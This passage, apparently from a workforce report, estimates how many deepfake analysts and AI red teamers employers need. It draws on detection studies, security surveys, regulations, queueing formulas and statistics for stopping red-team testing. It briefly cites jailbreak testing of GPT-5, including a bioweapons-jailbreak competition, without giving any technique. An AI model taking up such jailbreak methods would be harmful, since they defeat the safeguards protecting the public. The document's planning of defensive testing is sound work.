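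Rettinger and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which detectors screen all the files first and examiners look at the ones the detectors flag, but their own results are an argument against it. The best detector missed 30% of the fakes, so about 27 of the 90 would never have reached an examiner. All three detectors missed all ten fakes from HeyGen, a commercial tool for making videos of people, so running all three wouldn't have caught those. A detector's confidence score could stay high even when it had missed a fake, which makes it hard to know when to overrule the detector.

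Three forensic tools that highlight suspicious areas of a picture had the opposite weakness. On a separate set of 100 images, an investigator using them caught 83% to 87% of the fakes but correctly identified only 38% to 70% of the real pictures. The tools often marked ordinary compression or resizing as suspicious. They might be useful for a second look, but they would be unreliable for making the final decision.

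Pooling several people's answers is another option, but it helps only if most of them tend to be right. If five people make their mistakes independently and each is right 57% of the time, like the untrained super-recognisers, a majority vote is right about 63% of the time. At 42%, the rate for ordinary people in one of Gray and colleagues' tests, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Experiments partly fit this pattern. In the study PsyPost describes, pooling small groups' answers helped super-recognisers but not ordinary people, though another study did find a benefit for ordinary people.

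In practice, people's mistakes are rarely independent. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) points out that repeated exposure can make a false claim seem true, a particular problem with viral deepfakes. Five colleagues who have all seen the same clip many times could share that bias. A small team of analysts would do better to record their judgements separately before discussing them.

### From isolated clips to real cases

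Most of these experiments give people less time and information than an analyst has. Gray and colleagues' participants had at most ten seconds for each face, and untrained ordinary people typically answered in under two. An analyst may have hours, other copies of the file and people to ask. In 2022, Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, had a video call with someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv, which Ramon and colleagues describe as a deepfake. She became suspicious after about 15 minutes because of what he said about Ukrainian refugees, and diplomats confirmed the deception. A test using silent clips of strangers couldn't measure that kind of judgement.

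An analyst can decline to answer, but most experiments make people choose between real and fake. Chandra and colleagues' labellers could search for the original source and answer "unknown". Whenever two of them disagreed about an image, one had answered "unknown". If they had been forced to choose, some of those "unknown" answers would have been errors.

In other ways the experiments are easier than the job. Fakes often make up about half the items, whereas an analyst may see far fewer, so a larger share of the items they flag will be real. Bray and colleagues used faces exactly as the generator produced them, but a fraudster can make a hundred and use the most convincing one. Participants also know that they should look for fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had no such warning scored 51%, compared with 66% in the earlier study, though the viewing conditions also differed. An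 employer may therefore benefit from having someone whose job is to look for fakes, even if that person is no better than others at spotting them.

In December 2025 an AI-generated picture appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, after a minor earthquake. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. An analyst with the trained group's 81% accuracy could hardly have advised Network Rail to keep the trains running from the picture alone, but might have been able to after phoning somebody near the bridge.

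## What employers and laws say about hiring

Employers have said much more about why they hire security staff in general than about why they hire red team specialists or deepfake analysts. SANS and GIAC's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) is based on a survey of 947 people, mostly security managers, with some human resources staff. SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, gain business when employers decide their staff lack skills.

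### Missing skills or missing staff

SANS and GIAC had survey respondents choose between two problems, and 60% chose missing skills while 40% chose missing staff. A year earlier, the split was 52% to 48%. The press release, SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), words the options as "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff", but the chart in the report labels them "Current team has a gap in skills" and "Unable to hire enough people". The two wordings could get different answers, because a manager with no budget for another post has too few staff but might not call that being unable to hire.

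Respondents had to choose one problem, so the survey also can't identify employers that have both. It found that workload and understaffing were the most common source of stress in security teams, at 46%. ISACA (2025), an association for technology and security professionals, found that 55% of security teams were understaffed. Rob Lee, the chief of research at SANS, wants the industry to "stop counting open positions" and invest in its existing staff. SANS would profit if employers followed that advice, and the survey only partly supports it.

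A larger survey by ISC2 (2025), which also certifies security professionals, had similar findings. ISC2 questioned 16,029 people in May and June 2025, and MeriTalk reports that 59% saw critical or significant skills shortages on their teams. ISC2 declined to publish an estimate of the worldwide staff shortage because respondents thought missing skills mattered more. ISC2 has much the same commercial interest as SANS, so its survey isn't a fully independent check.

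SANS and GIAC also report that AI has affected team size or structure at 74% of organisations. The effect was slight at 31%. Respondents rated the size of the effect but not its direction, so the 74% could include teams that grew, shrank or changed tasks. Far fewer reported headcount cuts, 16% according to the text and 18% according to one chart. The true figure could be higher, because respondents could name at most three effects of AI and a company that had cut staff might have picked three others.

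Respondents also named jobs that AI was changing. Red teamers and penetration testers came last of the eight jobs listed, at 15%, below forensics analysts at 17%. Security analysts, who monitor alerts, came first at 32%. SANS describes these answers as "role reductions", though the chart's title refers only to changing tasks. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports that SANS speakers included hiring freezes and reshaped roles in these reductions, as well as layoffs.

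### How many employers have an AI red teamer

In the SANS survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation had created or filled the role of AI red team specialist. This is evidently a share of everyone who answered the question, since 28% answered "none", although the report presents it as a share of the organisations that added AI roles. Among those organisations, the figure would be about 32%.

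Even 23% looks high. It would mean roughly 200 organisations in this survey alone, while the job tracker behind SANS's careers guide found only hundreds of AI security vacancies of all kinds. 42% of respondents came from organisations with security teams of ten people or fewer, which rarely have room for such a narrow specialist. Some employers probably gave the title or duty to existing staff, which would count as "created or filled". Managers interested in AI may also have been more willing to take part. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employers have assigned someone to red team AI, but it doesn't show how many people do this full time.

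The nine AI roles on the list didn't include a deepfake analyst, and no published employer survey appears to have counted such jobs. Surveys about deepfakes, such as Gartner's survey of security chiefs, have mostly measured how often companies face attacks.

### Whether regulation drives hiring

According to SANS Institute, regulation affected hiring at 40% of organisations in 2025 and 95% in 2026. For the 95% figure, SANS asked how strongly regulation affects hiring, and 5% answered that it had no effect. But when SANS asked in the same survey which regulations had affected hiring, 38% answered "no impact", which would mean regulation affected 62% of organisations. Perhaps some people whose hiring was unaffected skipped the question about strength, but SANS doesn't explain the difference.

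The report also doesn't give the wording of the 2025 question. If that question asked which regulations had affected hiring, the fair comparison is between 40% and 62%, a rise of 22 points instead of 55. If it was a yes-or-no question, people who noticed only a slight effect may have answered no in 2025 but counted towards the 95% in 2026. Without the 27% who called the effect slight, the 2026 figure is 68%. Regulation probably did affect more employers in 2026, but the 55-point jump isn't reliable. GIAC's *Regulation is Reshaping the Cyber Workforce* repeats the 55-point figure when discussing the growing urgency of validating skills, which is the purpose of GIAC's own certificates.

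Of the five sets of rules that the survey names, two are European rules on cybersecurity, two apply to the US military and its contractors, and one comes from the US financial regulator. None of them is an AI law. NIS2, the broader of the European rules, had affected hiring for 46% of respondents in Europe and 30% worldwide. A GIAC director gave these figures in a webinar, and they appear in the slides of NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026).

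Regulation doesn't always lead to new jobs either. Asked what regulation had changed, 54% of survey respondents said they were adding skills to existing jobs, 53% said they needed specialists for new roles, and 40% said they were hiring more people with the same skills. The report twice gives 54% as the share creating new specialist roles, a figure apparently taken from the wrong bar of its own chart. The respondents who needed specialists may not have hired them. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, told a security conference that compliance was making teams add skills, "not necessarily headcount".

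### Who buys deepfake detection

In late 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the firm PUBLIC to study the market for deepfake detection. PUBLIC reviewed the literature, consulted experts and mapped the companies that sell detectors. The resulting DSIT report, *Deepfake detection technology*, came out on March 26, 2026.

Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector* lists the main uses of deepfake detection as fraud prevention, identity checks, content moderation, national security and law enforcement. The study forecasts that banks and insurers will buy more of it as fraudsters' methods change, and identifies corporate security, the media and social platforms as potential markets.

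CoinGeek reports that the study identified 59 suppliers, with 23 based in the United States and seven in the UK. The number had grown by nearly 380% since 2017, which implies there were about 12 then. Some 83% are micro or small businesses. The suppliers have raised an average of £25 million each, but many are at the earliest funding stages, so a few well-funded companies probably pull up the average.

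Several things hold back the market for deepfake detection. Detectors are expensive to develop, and representative training data is scarce. Customers doubt that detectors are reliable, and they have some reason to, because detectors perform much worse outside the laboratory. Suppliers measure accuracy in different ways on different files, so a bank can't easily compare two products. Public bodies in the UK often buy through approved frameworks, which some American suppliers find hard to join.

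Legal uncertainty gives online platforms another reason to delay hiring analysts. The UK's Online Safety Act covers illegal deepfakes, but companies in the industry think it is unclear how the Act applies to synthetic media. The study says this leads platforms to "wait and see". Ofcom, which enforces the Act, suggests that platforms use both software and human reviewers to tell real content from fake, but says its suggestions "are not requirements".

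Some platforms build their own tools instead of buying them. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2025) notes that more in-house development may affect demand for commercial products. It also records £48 million of public spending on 122 safety technology contracts in 2024, averaging about £390,000 each. Safety technology covers much more than deepfakes, so this spending is a poor measure of demand for detectors.

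Biometric Update and CoinGeek describe customers who buy tools or wait, and neither reports any hiring analysts. Some customers may still hire them, and a study of companies that sell software could easily miss this.

### Duties to test, disclose and employ

A law can require a company to test its products, disclose information about its testing or staff, or employ particular people. Only the last requirement creates jobs directly, though a company may also hire people to run tests or write reports.

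The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, has unusually detailed requirements for the people who test AI models. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the drafters expected to be about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The code is voluntary, as CSET points out, but the EU's AI Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't follow the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

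A developer that signs the code must test how well its safeguards hold up against attacks such as jailbreaking, which amounts to a duty to red team. The people who evaluate a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the danger in question. The code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience
- having designed a test that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
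- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

Any one of these qualifications can be enough, so an experienced hacker doesn't need a degree. OpenAI's advertisement for a biosafety specialist has a higher requirement of eight years' experience.

Developers must also give evaluators computing power, engineering support and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most risks. SecureBio and FAR.AI had less time to test OpenAI's models, with 18 calendar days and one week respectively. This doesn't show that OpenAI fell short of the code, since 20 days is only an example and the company's own evaluators may have had longer.

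The code requires "adequate staffing" but doesn't define "adequate". A developer that uses outside evaluators can accept their assurance that they have enough people. The code's glossary describes one kind of attacker that developers must guard against as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer might use this as a rough guide when planning a security exercise, but the code doesn't require a red team of that size.

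Signatories need outside evaluators as well as their own. The outside evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, which could be a problem for a testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company. A developer can go without them if the new model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. An open call lasting 20 business days would count as a search. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

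The code also covers model theft. It calls for frequent red teaming of networks and buildings, bug bounties for public-facing systems, and a security team to watch for intrusions. These measures come close to requiring developers to employ people, but the work is ordinary security, and a developer could presumably pay a firm to do it.

The deadlines for reporting incidents may affect staffing more than the word "adequate" does. A developer has two days to report that its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report must include the chain of events as far as the developer knows it. A company would struggle to meet these deadlines without investigators on its staff or on call.

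Other laws mostly require disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms publish the number of people who moderate content in each EU language, along with their qualifications and training, but not how many of them check for deepfakes. The Act also requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, rather than leave them entirely to software, and requires very large platforms to have at least one compliance officer.

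California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that promises tests in its framework must carry them out. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to use any.

| Rule | What it requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Testing of safeguards, usually with outside evaluators, and "adequate" staff | Test |
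| EU Digital Services Act | Published numbers of moderators by language | Disclose |
| EU Digital Services Act | Qualified staff to supervise complaints, and at least one compliance officer | Employ |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and disclosure of outside evaluators' role | Disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Disclose |
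| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Submit to outside checks |

None of these duties requires a specific number of red team specialists or deepfake analysts. The only minimum in the table is one compliance officer, who doesn't need to know anything about deepfakes. The Illinois audits may create more jobs at auditing firms than at AI developers, because developers can't independently audit themselves.

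### Why employers hire, retrain or buy

Moving existing staff into new work is well documented in security generally. Microsoft's security workforce grew from roughly 8,000 to over 30,000 after 2023 as the company gave security roles to product engineers, according to a case study by SANS and GIAC. At the pharmaceutical company Bayer, a manager took one weekend to assemble an information protection team from staff across the company. Bayer's security chief estimated the same results would otherwise have taken at least a year and a half. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither team was set up to red team AI.

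Fewer employers now seem to retrain people from outside security. ISACA found that 29% of enterprises had trained other staff to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier. Yet 46% of its respondents said more than half of their current security staff had come from other fields. In Computer Weekly's *Europe leads shift from cyber security 'headcount gap' to skills-based hiring*, Sean Mason of United Airlines says, "We hire for traits; we can train the rest". That could work for a bank that wants its fraud staff to check suspicious calls, but a programmer can't become a virologist by taking a short course.

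Retraining can also be quicker and cheaper than hiring. In the SANS survey, 55% of respondents said filling a senior security post took six months or longer, which is too slow for a developer with a model due in three months. At the NIST webinar, labour market analyst Will Markow estimated that employers save more than $10,000 for each new skill they develop in existing staff instead of hiring for it. He also estimated that dropping requirements for particular certificates cuts average salary costs by $9,000. The slides don't show how he calculated either number.

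Buying a service is well documented too. OpenAI has repeatedly used outside testing firms, and the supply of such firms appears to be growing. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* puts the number of AI security providers at 66 in a 2025 study and 111 in a 2026 one, though the second study may have found more of those that already existed. Among organisations that pay outside firms to manage their security, 65% told SANS they wanted round-the-clock coverage, 49% wanted to save money, and fewer cited a lack of staff or skills. Round-the-clock coverage would also suit a company that gets suspicious calls at any hour, but nobody has asked buyers of deepfake detection services for their reasons.

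There are documented cases of employers hiring for some security jobs to comply with regulations. Bayer, for example, has more than 25 regional security offices, whose officers are responsible for complying with local regulations. The claim that employers hire AI red teamers for this reason is only an assertion, since no named employer in these sources describes hiring one because of a law.

The claim that companies hire after an incident is plausible but made without evidence. In the SANS survey, 27% linked breaches to missing skills, but SANS didn't report whether those organisations then hired anyone. Pogorelec claims in the title of an article that deepfakes become a board priority "once an executive falls for one", but this concerns attention rather than hiring. By contrast, Reuters doubled its video verification team while deepfakes were still rare.

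Budgets limit hiring. In the SANS survey, 36% named budget as the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, compared with 17% who named a lack of qualified candidates. Spending on AI can increase or reduce staffing. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) quotes an ISACA director who says that companies with mature AI programmes need extra security staff, at least temporarily. It also quotes Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant, who says many laid-off security workers have told him their employers were cutting payroll to pay for AI. Both describe what they have seen and give no figures. None of these employers or recruiters describes setting the size of a red team or a deepfake analysis team as a fixed share of the budget.

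## How the number of specialists can be calculated

No regulator, professional body or employer appears to have published a staffing standard for either job, such as analysts per million uploads or testers per model. The EU code of practice calls only for AI developers to have "adequate" staff. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes the definition of red teaming as "fuzzier" in AI than in computer security, which may be one obstacle to setting a standard.

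Staffing figures exist for some related jobs. *Baseline for Security Operations*, guidance from the Western Australian government's WA SOC, recommends starting with the equivalent of two full-time security analysts and adding one for every 1,000 to 2,000 employees. An organisation with 10,000 employees would therefore need 7 to 12. That ratio wouldn't suit deepfake analysts, because a platform with 500 employees may receive millions of uploads. SANS (2025) gives 10 full-time staff as the baseline for a security operations centre, but this figure comes from a survey of how many staff employers have, which may differ from how many they need.

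TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide for people who enforce online platforms' rules, lists factors a manager should consider, including the volume of content, the time each review takes, how soon an answer is needed and whether the team must work around the clock. It gives no staffing ratio, but general workload methods turn these factors into a number of people. In the examples that follow, inputs without a named source are illustrative.

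### Checking media by volume

APCO (2005), an association for emergency call centre staff, published a staffing workbook that balances hours of work against hours of workers' time. Applied to a team that checks whatever a detector flags, the method looks like this:

Full-time equivalents = (flagged items × hours per item) ÷ (working hours per person × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of working hours that people spend on cases. APCO calls it "agent occupancy" and suggests a target of about 80% for a large call centre.

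For example, a platform might receive 200,000 items a month, of which 200 (0.1%) are fake. If its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the 199,800 genuine items, it produces 180 true flags and 1,998 false ones. Reviewing all 2,178 flags at 20 minutes each takes 726 hours. If each analyst has 110 working hours a month and spends 80% of them, or 88 hours, on cases, the platform needs about 8.3 full-time equivalents.

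The next table changes one of these illustrative inputs at a time.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Hours a month | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 1,998 | 726 | 8.3 |
| Twice as many fakes | 360 | 1,996 | 785 | 8.9 |
| Detector catches every fake | 200 | 1,998 | 733 | 8.3 |
| False positive rate of 2% | 180 | 3,996 | 1,392 | 15.8 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 180 | 200 | 127 | 1.4 |

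Doubling the false positive rate adds more than seven analysts, while doubling the number of fakes adds less than one, because the platform has 999 genuine items for every fake. Even if the detector flagged all 200 fakes, they would make up less than a tenth of the analysts' work. False flags outnumber true ones until the false positive rate falls below about 0.09%. The same platform would need about 60 analysts at the 8% rate from the small trial of 50 video clips.

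A platform could therefore save more by improving its detector, or by raising the score at which it flags an item, than by training analysts to work faster. But with a higher threshold, the platform usually misses more fakes. If the change cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the share of fakes caught to 60%, the platform would need 1.2 full-time equivalents, about seven fewer, but would miss 80 fakes a month instead of 20.

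Hiring more analysts to check flagged items can't recover the fakes the detector misses. In the original example, 20 fakes remain among 197,822 unflagged items, or about one in 9,900. An analyst who checked unflagged items at random would need an average of about 3,300 hours to find one, which is three years' work. Random checks can help estimate how many fakes the detector misses, but they are a very slow way to find them.

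The analysts make mistakes too, and every false flag is another chance to make one. If they judged 95% of flagged items correctly, they would confirm 171 of the 180 fakes but wrongly call about 100 of the 1,998 genuine items fake, so more than a third of the items they called fake would be genuine. A second review before the platform removes an item would reduce these errors, but the formula would have to include the extra hours.

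### Getting the inputs right

The time per item should be an average over all cases, including the slow ones. If analysts clear 95% of flags in 5 minutes, but the other 5% take four hours each because somebody has to trace the original and write a report, the average is nearly 17 minutes. A manager who used the typical time of 5 minutes would plan for 2.1 full-time equivalents when the team needed 6.9. APCO warns against a similar mistake with phone records. In its example, a call lasts one minute, but entering data and checking the address takes another minute and a half, so a worker can handle 24 calls an hour, not 60.

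APCO also tells managers to count duplicate calls about the same incident, since somebody has to answer each one. Duplicate files take less work because a platform can match them to a file that an analyst has already judged and apply the same decision. If a viral clip is uploaded 500 times, an analyst may need to check it fully only once. The analysts' workload then depends more on the number of different files than on the number of uploads.

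Working hours are easy to overestimate. A full-time American job has 2,080 paid hours a year, but in APCO's example holidays, sickness and breaks take up 400 of them, leaving 1,680, or 140 a month. The deepfake example uses 110 hours a month to leave room for training, meetings and learning about new generators. With 140 hours, the platform would need 6.5 full-time equivalents instead of 8.3. A manager can also subtract the same time twice by mistake, for example by leaving meetings out of the 110 hours and then lowering utilisation to allow for them.

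Analysts who have a day to respond to an upload can also have higher utilisation than emergency call takers, because they can work through a backlog during quiet hours. Call takers have to spend part of each shift waiting for calls, and APCO expects smaller centres to keep them busy only 60% to 70% of the time. However, the stress of viewing disturbing material could be a good reason to keep analysts' utilisation low.

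Staff also leave, and their replacements need training before they can take a full share of cases. APCO allows for this by multiplying the number of full-time equivalents by one plus the annual turnover rate. With an illustrative rate of 15%, 8.3 becomes 9.5.

If the platform hired only four analysts, they could check 1,056 of the 2,178 flags each month, and the backlog would grow by 1,122. If they chose items at random, they would see about 87 of the 180 fakes the detector had flagged. They could probably prevent more harm by starting with the items with the highest scores or the largest audiences, though a convincing fake may well have a low score.

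WA SOC applies the same method on a much smaller scale. An organisation with 50 to 200 employees might have 40 to 60 security incidents a month, at 15 minutes each. WA SOC counts this as 10 hours a month, which is right for 40 incidents, but 60 would take 15 hours. Another 20 hours a quarter to improve the detection software brings the total to 200 hours a year. That is too little for one full-time post, so WA SOC suggests paying an outside firm, from 40,000 Australian dollars a year.

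### Urgent cases and waiting time

A manager can't tell from a monthly total of files how long someone will wait for an answer. Three urgent files may arrive within five minutes and none in the next hour. A bank holding a payment or an editor holding a story needs enough analysts on duty to deal with such clusters.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed the mathematics for this in the early twentieth century, for telephone exchanges. Call centres still use his formula, Erlang C. UCA's *Minimum Standards Suggestions* for emergency call centres in Utah recommends using Erlang C software to set the minimum number of call takers.

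The first step is to calculate the load, *a*, which is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. For example, if six urgent cases arrive every hour and each takes 20 minutes, *a* is 2, which means two analysts are busy on average. The number on duty, *c*, has to be higher than *a*. Exactly two analysts could keep up only if every case arrived just as one of them became free, so in practice the queue would keep growing.

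The chance that a new case has to wait is B ÷ (S + B), where:

- B = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)
- S = 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*^(*c* − 1) ÷ (*c* − 1)!

B stands for the situations where all the analysts are busy, and S for those where at least one is free. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The average wait, including cases that don't wait, is the chance of waiting multiplied by the time per case and divided by (*c* − *a*).

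With three analysts, B is (8 ÷ 6) × 3, or 4, and S is 1 + 2 + 2, or 5. The chance of waiting is 4 in 9, or 44%. Multiplying this by 20 minutes and dividing by 1 gives an average wait of about 9 minutes.

| Analysts on duty | Share of time busy | Cases that have to wait | Average wait | Cases that wait over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 8.9 minutes | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 1.7 minutes | 2% |
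| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.4 minutes | 0.3% |

The fourth analyst cuts the average wait by about seven minutes, and the fifth by just over one minute. APCO's figures for call centres also show that one worker makes less difference in a larger team. In a centre that handles 57 calls every half-hour, losing one of ten workers raises the average wait from 30 to 83 seconds. In a centre that handles 346 calls every half-hour, losing one of 50 workers raises it from 30 to 50 seconds.

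An employer still has to decide what wait is acceptable. UCA's target is to answer 95% of emergency calls within 15 seconds. The deepfake team would need six people on duty to meet that target, and they would be busy only a third of the time. Since the check takes 20 minutes, the two extra analysts would hardly change how soon the customer got an answer, and shortening the check would help more.

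Small teams have shorter waits when they pool their analysts. If two newsrooms each had two analysts and three urgent cases an hour, the average wait at each would be nearly 7 minutes. If they shared all four analysts, the wait would fall to 1.7 minutes, because one newsroom's analysts would no longer sit idle while the other's cases queued. This is another argument for shared services like the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force.

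Erlang C assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that no case leaves the queue before it is handled, and that all workers are equally fast. It also assumes a particular spread of handling times, with many short cases and a few long ones. In *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison compared the formula with a simulation that relaxed many of its assumptions, and found that the formula's predictions could be significantly wrong.

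Deepfake cases probably fit the assumptions worse than ordinary calls do. A disaster or an election can produce dozens of suspect files at once, and fraudsters who find a method that works may use it on many targets in the same week. Three analysts can handle nine cases an hour. If arrivals doubled from six to twelve an hour for two hours, about six cases would pile up, and clearing them would take about two hours after arrivals returned to normal. Some customers would give up waiting and make the payment or publish the video. An employer that expects such surges needs a list of analysts it can call in, because it can't tell from the average arrival rate how many it will need.

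### Covering nights and weekends

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 24 × 365, or 8,760, hours a year. Dividing this by APCO's 1,680 available hours per person gives 5.2 people, and APCO's allowance for 15% turnover raises that to about six. If each person is available for 110 hours a month, as in the earlier example, the seat needs 6.6 people before turnover, so five people per seat is a minimum.

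The number of specialists needed can change even when the work doesn't. Virginia's prisons had been planning on 5.19 officers for each round-the-clock post. CGL Companies' *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024) used three years of records on leave, training and breaks to raise this figure to 6.30, which meant 1,353 more staff for the same posts. Turnover accounted for part of the increase because new officers needed 640 hours of training and typically waited another 200 hours for a place at the academy. Employers of deepfake analysts have no such academy, but their new hires also need time before they can cover a night shift alone.

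For many employers, this minimum matters more than the number of cases. A bank with ten suspicious calls a week, at 20 minutes each, has less than three and a half hours of work. To have a dedicated analyst available around the clock, it would need at least five people, who would spend 2% of their time on cases. It would make more sense to train fraud staff who are already on duty, or to pay a firm whose night shift serves many clients.

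An employer with more cases can vary the number of analysts on duty. Keeping four at work day and night would take about 21 full-time equivalents. If only one urgent case an hour arrived during an eight-hour night, a single analyst could handle the work with an average wait of 10 minutes. Having four analysts on duty for 16 hours and one for the other eight would reduce the total to about 16. The night analyst would have nobody nearby to give a second opinion, so the employer might also want a colleague on call.

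### Red teaming around releases

A red team can plan its work further ahead. For example, a developer might release six models a year and test each for five kinds of risk, such as biology and hacking. It might assign two people to each kind of risk, so that they can check each other's findings, and give them 20 working days per model. The EU code also uses 20 business days as an example of enough time.

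6 releases × 5 areas × 2 people × 20 days = 1,200 person-days

If each person works 200 days a year, which is close to the 210 eight-hour days in APCO's 1,680 hours, the developer needs six people on average. But each release needs all five pairs, or ten people, at once. Six permanent staff could do only 720 of the 1,200 person-days during the release periods, even if none of them took leave then. For the rest of the year, they would have no release to test.

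APCO advises emergency call centres to plan for the peak. A developer that did so would employ ten red teamers but use only 60% of their 2,000 working days for release testing. It could instead employ six and hire four contractors for each release, for a total of 480 contractor days a year. The four employees they replaced would have been paid for 800 days, so contractors would be cheaper if they cost less than about 1.7 times as much per day as employees. This assumes the employees would do nothing useful between releases. If they would spend that time building test software or reviewing bounty reports, the developer could justify employing more of them permanently.

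The choice between contractors and employees depends on the type of work as well as the cost. TSPA recommends contractors for content moderation work that is temporary or still changing, and employees for high-risk investigations that need access to sensitive information. A red team could divide its work in a similar way, with permanent staff handling the most dangerous findings and contractors covering some of the rest. The 1,200 days don't include the time permanent staff would have to spend briefing the contractors and checking their reports.

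The time available for testing affects the peak number of testers more than the average. If the developer allowed only 10 working days, the same 200 person-days per release would need 20 people at once, but the average would still be six. Two releases in the same month would also need 20. Adding staff can't always make up for a short deadline, because some attacks build on earlier ones and a tester can't recheck a safeguard until somebody has repaired it. Five extra days for retesting each release would bring the annual total to 1,500 person-days, or 7.5 people on average.

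A developer can use the same method to compare more and less ambitious plans. Cutting the areas from five to four would reduce the peak from ten people to eight, but nobody would test the fifth risk. The formula can't determine whether that gap would be acceptable, or whether two people can search an area properly in 20 days.

### When to stop testing

To judge whether 20 days is enough, the team can work out how high the failure rate could still be if it has found no failures. If a test fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* tries without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, because with a higher rate, *n* tries would produce no failures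 less than 5% of the time.

Fifty clean attempts therefore put the rate below only about 6%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more.

| Rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Time by hand at 5 minutes each (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The attempts in the last row would take one person about 15 years, so only software could make that many. Software would also have to grade most of the replies. If it detected only half of the failures, a test that found none would put the true failure rate below 6 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*, and the team would need twice as many attempts to reach the same limit.

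A team can use the failures it has already found to estimate whether more searching is likely to reveal new types. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of failure types the team has seen exactly once by the total number of failures found. The result is the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

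For example, if a team has 40 findings of 12 types and has seen six of those types only once, the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is about 6 in 40, or 15%. If the team later has 100 findings and has seen only two types once, the chance drops to 2%. The biologists who tested GPT-5 reported a possible jailbreak about every eight hours. At that rate, the team would need about 53 hours to find a new type at the first stage and 400 at the second. A manager might then move the testers to a risk they had searched less thoroughly.

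The competition to get bioweapons help from GPT-5 produced 277 good reports that used six techniques. If each report used one technique, at most five of the six could have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another good report would use a new technique is therefore at most 5 in 277, or 1.8%. More attempts by the same crowd would probably have produced mostly repeats.

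The estimate depends on how the team sorts its findings. Counting every change of wording as a new type would produce many types that had appeared only once, making the search seem far from finished, while lumping all role-playing attacks together could make the same search look complete. The team should therefore write down its categories before testing. The estimate also ignores severity, so a 2% chance of a new type may be worth pursuing if that type could be catastrophic.

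Both methods assume that the attempts are like a random sample of what will happen later, but red teamers build on what has worked, and their software may produce thousands of variations on a few ideas. If 3,000 attempts consist of 100 groups of 30 near-copies, and those in each group nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 100 independent tries. Using the rule of three, it can then exclude only rates above 3%, rather than those above 0.1%.

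Attackers' attempts aren't a random sample either. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could work, and an attacker needs only one. The estimate also doesn't cover new attacks or attacks adapted to the model's replies.

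Even when a low failure rate is estimated correctly, a persistent person can still make the system fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then share the method, and the system's failure rate against people who copy it will be much higher than 0.1%.

After a developer changes a model or its filters, the earlier clean attempts no longer describe the system that customers will use. The team has to repeat at least some of them, including tests of requests that the change wasn't supposed to affect. Good–Turing estimates also go out of date after such a change, or when new testers arrive with different ideas. A team that has almost stopped finding new types may have run out of ideas before finding all the model's weaknesses, so a short trial with a few outsiders is a useful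 check before stopping.

### Weighing cost against expected loss

In principle, an employer should keep adding specialists until the next one would cost more than the expected loss that person would prevent. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. For harms that happen often, the employer can estimate both from its own records.

The platform in the first example could choose between a low detection threshold, which requires 8.3 analysts and misses 20 fakes a month, and a high one, which requires 1.2 analysts and misses 80. If an analyst costs, say, $10,000 a month, the low threshold costs about $70,000 more a month and catches 60 more fakes, or roughly $1,200 per additional fake caught. The low threshold is worth the extra money if the average missed fake does more than $1,200 of damage.

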